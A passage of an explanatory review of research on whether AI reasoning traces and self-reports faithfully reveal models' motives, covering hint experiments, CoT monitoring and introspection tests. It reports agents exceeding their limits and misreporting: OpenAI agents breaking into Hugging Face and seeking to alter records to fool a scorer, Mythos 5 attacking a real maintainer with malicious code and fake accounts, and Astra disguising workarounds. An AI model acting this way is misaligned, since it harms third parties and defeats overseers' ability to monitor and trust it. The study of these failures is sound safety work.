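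*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Leaving out a cause makes an explanation incomplete, but the causes it cites may still be real. A model might check the chemistry in a question and also notice the hint, and both might contribute to its answer. This defence works less well when a model argues for a wrong answer that it would not have chosen without the hint. In that case, the arguments in its trace were not enough to produce the answer, even though they read as if they were.

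### Cutting and altering the reasoning

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether the written steps contribute to the answer, which a hint experiment doesn't show. They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered text. The answer often stayed the same, so in those cases the model had not needed the part they removed or corrupted.

Models' dependence on their written reasoning didn't rise or fall steadily with size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that Lanham and colleagues compared models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters and found that one with 13 billion depended on its reasoning the most. This is likely because the smallest models couldn't make good use of written steps, while the largest could answer many of the questions without them.

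If so, the test partly measures how easy the questions are. A good student who has to stop writing halfway through a calculation may still get the right answer by doing the rest mentally. The unfinished working would be a true record of how the student started.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers corrupted individual steps in a model's reasoning. The steps stopped influencing the answer about 70–85% of the way through the trace, so a model may keep writing reasons after its answer is fixed.

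Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that each of these tests detects a different problem. Hints can expose reasons that a model made up for an answer it had already reached. Cutting and altering the text can show that a model benefits from the extra computation of writing even though the words don't describe that computation, as with the rows of meaningless dots in the research Buckner describes. Researchers also reword traces without changing their meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would not see.

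### Unfaithful reasoning about ordinary questions

Few people hide answers in the data attached to their questions, so hint experiments may exaggerate the problem. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in naturally worded prompts. They asked models pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that repeatedly answers yes to both probably has a bias towards yes, but its trace contains facts about the rivers chosen to support each answer.

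GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this systematic way on 13% of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length before answering. Unfaithful reasoning therefore occurred without planted hints, but it was rare in the best reasoning models of the time on questions of this kind.

### Tasks that require written steps

A model needs almost no calculation to notice an answer in a hint and repeat it. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's study, therefore thought the study should barely reduce confidence in reading reasoning traces for safety. The commenter hoped this method would work for reasoning that is too long for a model to do without writing it down.

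*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a technical argument for this view, based on the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models:

1. To produce a token, a Transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. This is called a forward pass.
2. When the model works on a later token, each layer can also use results from earlier tokens, but only results from lower layers.
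3. The only way for a result to get from the top layer back to the bottom is for the model to write a token and then read it.
4. Any sufficiently long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, must therefore pass through the written text.

If each layer performs one step, a network with 100 layers can perform 100 steps in a row before it has to write something down. A chain of 1,000 steps would have to pass through the text at least nine times.

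The argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the written reasoning. Davies and Bearman mention a report in which OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside its agents' reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow. The argument also shows only that long calculations must appear in the written reasoning, so influences that need no calculation could affect the model's actions without appearing there.

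In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recommends thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, instead of a narrative of the model's reasoning. To catch misbehaviour, a developer needs enough information to notice that something is wrong, not a list of every influence on the model. METR says its experiments suggest that traces may contain enough information for this.

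In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues tested the argument from difficulty by comparing easy hints with hard ones. An easy hint stated a wrong answer, while a hard hint gave a rule the model had to use to calculate the wrong answer. Google's Gemini models often followed easy hints without mentioning them. They rarely followed hard hints, and when they did, the calculation often appeared in the trace.

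Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment with 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and calculated

score = share of answers that followed the hint without mentioning it − share that matched the hint when there was no hint

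Suppose a model follows the hint on 24 of the 60 questions and mentions it on 6 of those. If the model would have given the hinted answer to 3 questions anyway, its score is 18/60 − 3/60 = 0.25.

With easy hints, the scores ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With hard hints, most scores fell close to zero, and GPT-5.5's fell to 0.05. The highest was 0.17, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of hard hint from the other models. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed hard hints too, but it nearly always mentioned them.

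These results support the argument, but they could also occur because a model that has to work through a hint in writing becomes less inclined to follow it. The experiment can't distinguish such a model from one that can't work out the hint at all.

Which model does the task also matters. When Dhoot and colleagues made the models find the hinted answer without writing a trace, accuracy on hints that involved multiplying large numbers fell by 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5, but by at most 12 for Opus 4.8. One model may therefore need to write down the steps of a calculation that another can do without writing them.

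Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. For each of five kinds of hard hint, every model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time, including the kinds it could solve without writing out its reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing out reasoning a habit. This is encouraging, but further training could weaken that habit, whereas it couldn't remove a limit on what a network can compute in one pass.

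They also used easy hints to test how training affects what a model mentions, comparing saved versions of the open model OLMo-3. After training on example responses, the model followed hints most often but also acknowledged it most often. It would often work out the right answer, note that the hint disagreed, and write that it was going with the hint anyway. After the next stage, in which it learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, it followed hints less often. But when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present the conclusion as its own. This is only one family of models, but it shows that a model can become harder to mislead while its traces become less informative about when it is misled.

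### What a trace can reveal about motives

The evidence for unfaithfulness and the argument from difficulty are compatible. A model may have to write out a long calculation, but it can slightly prefer one option without writing that down. This suggests that an agent's reasoning trace is usually better evidence of how it carried out a complicated plan than of why it preferred that plan.

Suppose a self-driving taxi compares two routes in writing, using distances, speed limits and road closures to estimate how long each would take. These estimates may determine its choice. But a learned preference for roads that were common in training, such as the river road, could make it slightly overestimate speeds there. This bias requires no extra step of reasoning, so it need not appear in the trace. The taxi would write that the river road is four minutes faster, and a passenger would have no reason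 to suspect the bias.

A motive is more likely to appear in an agent's written reasoning if the agent has to reason its way to it. The LessWrong commenter's example is a model that behaves well during training because it has concluded that its developers would otherwise change it. The model would leave evidence of this motive if it needed several written steps to reach that conclusion, but it might not if it could do so in a single forward pass.

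### Traces in late 2026

Models can quickly do more than they used to without writing out their reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this ability by how long a task takes a person. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately, the longest tasks it could do about half the time were probably those that take people 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

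Both estimates are rough, and their margins of error overlap. Astra got almost everything right on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers had to add 10 imaginary sets of longer tasks and assume that it would fail them all. The raw scores show the improvement more clearly. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 64% of the questions on a difficult science test and Astra answered 89%. On the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 28% and Astra scored 92%.

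Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra has a "looped" design, in which information could go through the same layers several times before the model produced a token. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Such a design would weaken the argument from difficulty, because the model could do more reasoning without writing it down.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how much the model's traces reveal, including when it acts as an agent. A second model, called a monitor, reads some or all of the record and answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, OpenAI changed something in Astra's surroundings, and the monitor had to tell whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to tell whether Astra was trying to cheat on a programming task.

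Monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote longer traces. Monitors that could read traces still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

However, longer traces didn't solve the problem in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent reason. Turpin and colleagues found much the same failure in 2023. Yet Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers to these questions more often than Sol did. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as an ordinary way to organise code, while Sol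 was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not take this as proof that Astra was deliberately evasive.

Other companies' results are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less in its more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and they measure faithfulness in different ways, so we can't tell from these results whose traces are most reliable.

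Even when an agent writes down a possible reason, it can be hard to tell whether the reason mattered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI's report summarises the results. In a group of runs likely to produce trouble, Astra always considered in its trace which targets it was allowed to attack, yet it often attacked others. It also frequently wrote that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked forbidden targets only because it had correctly concluded that they weren't real, it might behave better outside a simulation. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this thought had influenced Astra's actions, and was running further experiments to find out.

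### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. To work out the agents' motives, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used around 1,300 records of what they did and wrote.

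The investigators had AI systems list every motive that appeared in the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted access to, or information about, the program that would score their test, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scoring program for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The traces also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

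METR's staff didn't have time to check the classification in detail, and the two main motives were often hard to separate. The AI systems that read the records made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that their reports were misleading. It was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people could investigate by hand.

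There is some reason to think the agents reasoned openly. Many wanted to alter the records of their actions to fool the scoring program, but they didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, and they wrote about cheating quite freely. Their interest in the scoring program also fits their actions, since they spent days on joint projects to learn how it worked. So the evidence that understanding the program was one of their aims is much better than the evidence that it was any particular agent's main reason for joining.

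To settle that, investigators would need to rerun an agent from the moment it joined, give it the details of the scoring program at the start, and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. METR couldn't do this for the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident.

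## Can a model report accurately on its own decisions afterwards?

An investigator who can't rerun an agent can still ask it why it acted. A language model will nearly always answer. Its answer may read like a memory of the decision, but it may only repeat the kind of reason people usually give. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, that conversation alone can't distinguish introspection from confabulation. Researchers therefore alter a model's internal state and see whether its reports change, or compare its reports with an outsider's guesses.

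### What counts as introspection

A model's report about itself is introspective, in the strict sense, if it meets three conditions:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report depends on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- **Privileged access:** an outsider who saw the same behaviour could not work out the answer equally well.

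A model can give an inaccurate account of how it did simple arithmetic. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

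That explanation was a correct description of how to add. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it had learned to add by predicting numbers in text, so it could develop any method that worked.

A report can also be accurate without being grounded. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. With the same training, it would call itself a transformer even if it had a different architecture.

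Privileged access is harder to establish, as shown by a dispute over "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. When other researchers then asked a model to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. It seemed to be judging the sentence's style, which anyone could do. So *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares a model's reports on its own temperature with the guesses of other models that see the same prompt and sentence.

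One could reasonably drop this condition from the definition, since people who notice from their own sharp tone that they are annoyed have learned something true about themselves, even if everyone else in the room noticed too. But an investigator has good reason to keep it, because a report that an outsider could match adds nothing to the evidence, as with Nisbett and Wilson's participants.

Lindsey adds the condition that a model must register its internal state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" in response to the question, then write "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be accurate and would depend on the model's internal state, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself before writing "love". Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect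 evidence that models meet this condition.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

The cross-prediction test checks for privileged access as follows:

1. Researchers train a model, M1, to answer questions about how it would respond to various prompts.
2. They train a second model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour.
3. They ask both models how M1 would respond to new kinds of prompt, then run M1 on those prompts to check.

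The result is the difference between the two scores:

self-prediction advantage = M1's accuracy about M1 − M2's accuracy about M1

If M1 were relying only on patterns in the examples, M2 should do about as well, and a more capable M2 should do better.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the test on several models. Without reasoning in writing, the models had to answer questions about simple properties of a response, such as its second letter, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose a short-term option. Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time, an advantage of 16.7 percentage points for Llama. When the questions were about GPT-4o, it had an advantage of 12.8 points over Llama (49.4% against 36.6%). Each model was right about itself more often than the other model was, so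 the advantage can't be because one model was simply better at the task.

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also took a GPT-4o already trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 responses from a Claude model, which changed how it behaved on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it hadn't been trained to predict the new behaviour.

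Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. This would be a real use of internal information, but it would only allow the model to predict what it would write, not to explain why.

Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, because they couldn't write a whole story or review internally before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Of the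 questions tested, this is the closest to asking what influences a model's decisions.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections to the study. First, the models showed strong signs of introspection only after being trained to predict themselves. Before that training, GPT-4o scored 32.6%, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Second, a model may predict its own answers better than another model can simply because the two learned from different data. For example, a model whose training text mentioned Fuji unusually often would tend to produce "Fuji" both when completing the sentence and when predicting how it would end, so it could predict correctly without examining itself.

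The same paper tested models' knowledge of language without giving them any extra training. A model's knowledge of grammar shows up in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and researchers can also ask it directly whether a sentence is grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

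*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested more recent models on something much closer to reasons, the considerations that will decide a forecast (its cruxes). One model made forecasts, a model predicted their cruxes, and a model extracted the actual cruxes from the forecasts. The researchers varied which model did each job to see whether models predicted their own cruxes better than another model's. The advantage averaged only about one percentage point and was statistically significant in two of six comparisons. Changing the model that extracted the cruxes made a difference of 6 to 14 points.

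So models have shown a clear advantage in predicting a word or a letter, but almost none in predicting what their own arguments will depend on. The crux experiment also compares predictions only with what a forecaster wrote, so even a perfect score would not reveal the real influence on a forecast if it never appeared in the text.

### Describing habits learned from examples

A model may be able to describe its general tendencies even if it can't explain a particular decision. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as taking financial risks or writing insecure code, without naming the habit. The models could then describe it; for example, one trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure.

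A habit like that is easy to put into words, so it is hard to tell how precise such self-knowledge is. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used preferences that they could measure exactly. They trained versions of Qwen3, an open model, to make choices for 100 characters. For example, the model might choose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, based on its noise, price and three other features. Each character had a random weight for each feature and preferred the option with the higher score:

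score = Σ pᵢ × xᵢ, summed over the five features

Here pᵢ is the character's weight for a feature and xᵢ is the amount of that feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose, using only two features, that Gregor's weights are −2 for noise and +1 for price. He dislikes noise and likes paying more, which common sense would not suggest. A machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.5 scores −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. One with noise 0.6 and price 0.9 scores −1.2 + 0.9 = −0.3, so Gregor prefers the first.

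The training data contained only the correct choices, not the weights. In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model to state the weights, then compared its answers with the weights its choices implied. The table shows the correlations (1 is perfect agreement) for the largest version of the model at two stages of training.

| Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
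| The model's statements and its own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report what its choices were based on. Its reports then became fairly accurate without any training in reporting. Smaller versions of Qwen3 also learned to choose well, but their reports never became similarly accurate. In two of them, the stated weights tended to be lower where the real weights were higher.

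Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between models that reported accurately and models that didn't. As the model's reports improved, the information about its preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that this made the information available to the parts of the network that produce words. They also built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, where only one model in each pair reported accurately, and measured which parts of each model's training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

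This is good evidence of grounding, because it suggests that the accurate reporters used some of the same information for both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues call this introspection, which they define as accurate, grounded reporting. But an outsider could estimate the weights from enough of the model's choices, as Atkinson and colleagues do to check its reports. The reports therefore don't show privileged access, so they wouldn't count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition. The reports of insecure code probably wouldn't either.

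Such reports could still be useful to someone who talks to a model without having seen thousands of its choices. But the model in this experiment only had to give numbers for a few features the researchers had picked. The self-driving taxi's preference for roads that were common in its training would be harder to report, because a passenger probably wouldn't ask about that feature and the taxi might have no word for it.

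### Noticing a change in its own activations

Researchers can test grounding more directly by putting a known state into a model and asking it to report any change. In experiments up to late 2026, models often detected a change but were much worse at identifying what it was.

Lindsey used a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "ocean", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about that word and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

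A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the injected word, and then named the concept. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text, such as repeated mentions of the ocean, as an outside reader could. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the result.

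Many of the model's failures were odd. After one injection, it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept had clearly affected what it wrote, but it denied detecting one. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

Researchers have since replicated the basic result in models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that these models can detect an anomaly even when they can't reliably identify it, and that they confabulate concepts instead. Lindsey had seen signs of this in Claude, which sometimes reported an injected thought about such things as mirrors or Pennsylvania when the injected pattern was random and had no known meaning.

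The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when the researchers gave the model a document with information relevant to introspection. The same document improved the accuracy of a Qwen model.

Some philosophers and researchers worry that an injected state might cause a report directly, as in Lindsey's example about love, without the model registering anything about itself. The detection half of the test is harder to explain this way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays an argument that the pattern for a word like "ocean" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so it is hard to see why it would make the model say that one had occurred. In its own experiments, the paper found that detection relies on calculations spread across the network,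 and that the ability comes from the later stages of training rather than from the initial learning of text. It also reports that detection improved by about 50% when the researchers suppressed the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a model may deny noticing anything partly out of a habit of refusing.

However, a simple form of detection may require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 a list of nine sentences, altered its activations while it read one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the researchers made a strong change in the first layer, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 37.7% when they made the change a few layers later.

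Rubin and colleagues also trained a simple statistical program to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. The program was right 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time on an untrained network with random weights. An injection therefore leaves an obvious trace that spreads through the network by itself, and the model may only need to detect that trace. They don't rule out introspection, but they conclude that success on this task doesn't show that a model can inspect the rest of its computation.

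A state can also influence a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could even train the model to name the state without error. But however they asked, the model reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than it did after comparable control injections. Self-explanation matters most in similar situations, when something is driving a model's behaviour and nobody has taught the model to mention it.

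A failure like this doesn't prove that a model has no access to its internal states. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes rules for what each kind of result can show. If a model reports an injection no more often after a real one than after a sham, it has failed only that test, under those conditions. If it detects real injections but describes them no better than an outside observer could, it is sensitive to disturbances but hasn't shown that it can access their meaning. Much of the evidence from open models supports at most this second conclusion.

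### Explaining particular choices

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing reports on past decisions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation as if Claude had written it, then asked Claude about it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations from before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to say it had meant to write the word.

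The text was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. A true account of a decision needs this kind of grounding. But Claude had not chosen the word in either case, so it was wrong when it said that it had. Like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't picked, it accepted someone else's choice as its own, although here the researchers had tampered with its memory as well as its choice.

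Models can also explain a decision by saying what would have changed it. For example, a model that classifies a film review as negative might say that changing "dull" to "gripping" would have changed its answer to positive. Researchers can check this in the same way as with the bank's loan program. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested such explanations and found that the edits larger models suggested were more likely to change those models' decisions.

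Making the explanations more convincing didn't make them more faithful. When one version of the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits became smaller and closer to the ones people would choose, but were less likely to change the decision. The paper also cautions against treating even successful edits as direct access to a model's reasoning. Anyone who read the film review might suggest replacing "dull", so a model could do the same without introspection.

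### Stated values and conduct

People also ask models what they value or whether an action would be wrong, and may use the answers to explain the models' actions. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study that tested whether such answers match what models do.

The study followed an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the project. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated parts of the test, and the investigators wanted to know whether this explained the attack.

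When the record of a task grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then had the model continue the task in a simulated environment. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

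After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is the same kind of intervention test used on the household robot. Changing the information changed the model's stated judgment but not its conduct, so whatever produced the judgment was not controlling the attack. Five of the other six models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between judgment and conduct depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

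"This attack would harm a real person" states a normative reason against the attack, not the reason the model acted as it did. This judgment can be correct, and the model can give it reliably, even if it has no influence on what the model does. A developer who asks a model about its values and likes the answers therefore knows what the model says when asked, but still has to test how it behaves in the middle of a difficult task.

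The gap could arise in at least two ways. The model might consider the harm and attack anyway, or it might not consider the harm unless someone asks. The second seems common. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The task keeps the model's attention on the next step until a direct question draws it to the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they would need details of the training to confirm this.

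The reason Mythos 5 gave while it was acting is also doubtful. The model often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, but a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them most. Every invalid argument the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

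Careless mistakes should sometimes have counted against finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", assessing the evidence in a way that favoured conclusions that would let it finish. If so, its claim that "the maintainer is simulated" was more a result of its drive to complete the task than a reason for the attack. They acknowledge that their evidence about the source of this drive is indirect. They also studied only cybersecurity tasks, in simulated settings that some models recognised as tests. Opus 5.5, the one model that didn't attack, may have held back partly because it suspected that the researchers were testing its behaviour.

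In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, the researchers also compared what models wrote during a task with what they said about it afterwards. During the task, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of its answers. It may have suspected this earlier without writing it down, or it may have worked it out only when asked. An investigator who had only the later answers could easily conclude that the model had known during the task.

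## Can accurate self-explanation be trained or built in?

To train a model to explain its decisions truthfully, researchers have to score its explanations, which requires knowing why it made those decisions. They can't rely on the model's own account, because that is what they are trying to improve. If they reward whichever explanation sounds best, they teach the model to sound convincing, as could happen with the bank's loan program.

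Researchers have tried to get around this by planting known preferences in a model, running experiments to see what changes its answers, rewarding it for admitting faults, and testing whether its internal state can be rebuilt from a description of it.

### Planting known preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented characters, whose preferences they had set at random. They then asked the models how much weight each factor carried in those choices. Atkinson and colleagues later used much the same method on Qwen3.

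Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models to report their weights more accurately, using correct reports for 50 of the characters, and tested them on the other 50. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights implied by the trained models' choices.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
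| After training on reports too | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the variation in GPT-4o's weights that its reports accounted for rose from 29% to 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in research on people was about 0.80.

The training also helped with preferences that nobody had planted. When the models made choices for 100 new characters, such as between two cereals for Jean Valjean, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful, because most of a model's motives are not planted. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model might use common sense to guess both what Valjean would choose and why, which it could not do for random weights.

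Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, because learning to make the choices may also have taught them to describe those choices correctly. They tested only decisions that involve weighing a few named features. A company could use their method to teach the self-driving taxi to report a planted preference for quiet streets, but it would have to hope that the skill extended to the taxi's unplanned preference for roads that were common in its training.

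### Finding the cause by experiment

Researchers can also find a cause by changing something and rerunning the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used the results of such experiments as training data. In one kind, the researchers gave a model the text "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal state with the state produced by "Rome is the capital of". In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. They then trained models to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. The table shows how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were right on both points.

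| Model making the prediction | Internal state replaced | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's results | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests privileged access, since both learned from the same experiments. In a third task, describing what kind of text activates a given pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B, an older version of Llama did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, so having a similar network may matter more than being the same model. The trained models could handle new examples, but Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so they didn't show that learning to answer one kind helps with another.

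Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a much wider range of behaviour, taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots:

1. They collect 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts.
2. A second model looks for something unexpected in the responses.
3. An AI investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
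4. Another model judges how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the names of two settings in a short program led Google's Gemma 3 to misread it. The program generates random numbers, and Gemma 3 gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the settings were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

The researchers turned such results into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour, and trained two Qwen models on nearly 40,000 questions each. The training carried over to a different task. Users described a quarrel and said who they thought was at fault, and the model was asked whether its own verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its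 verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The far larger Qwen3.5 had always answered no, and after training it answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

Answering yes or no about a suggested cause is easier than naming the cause unprompted. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write full explanations, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. For other behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled strong models because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

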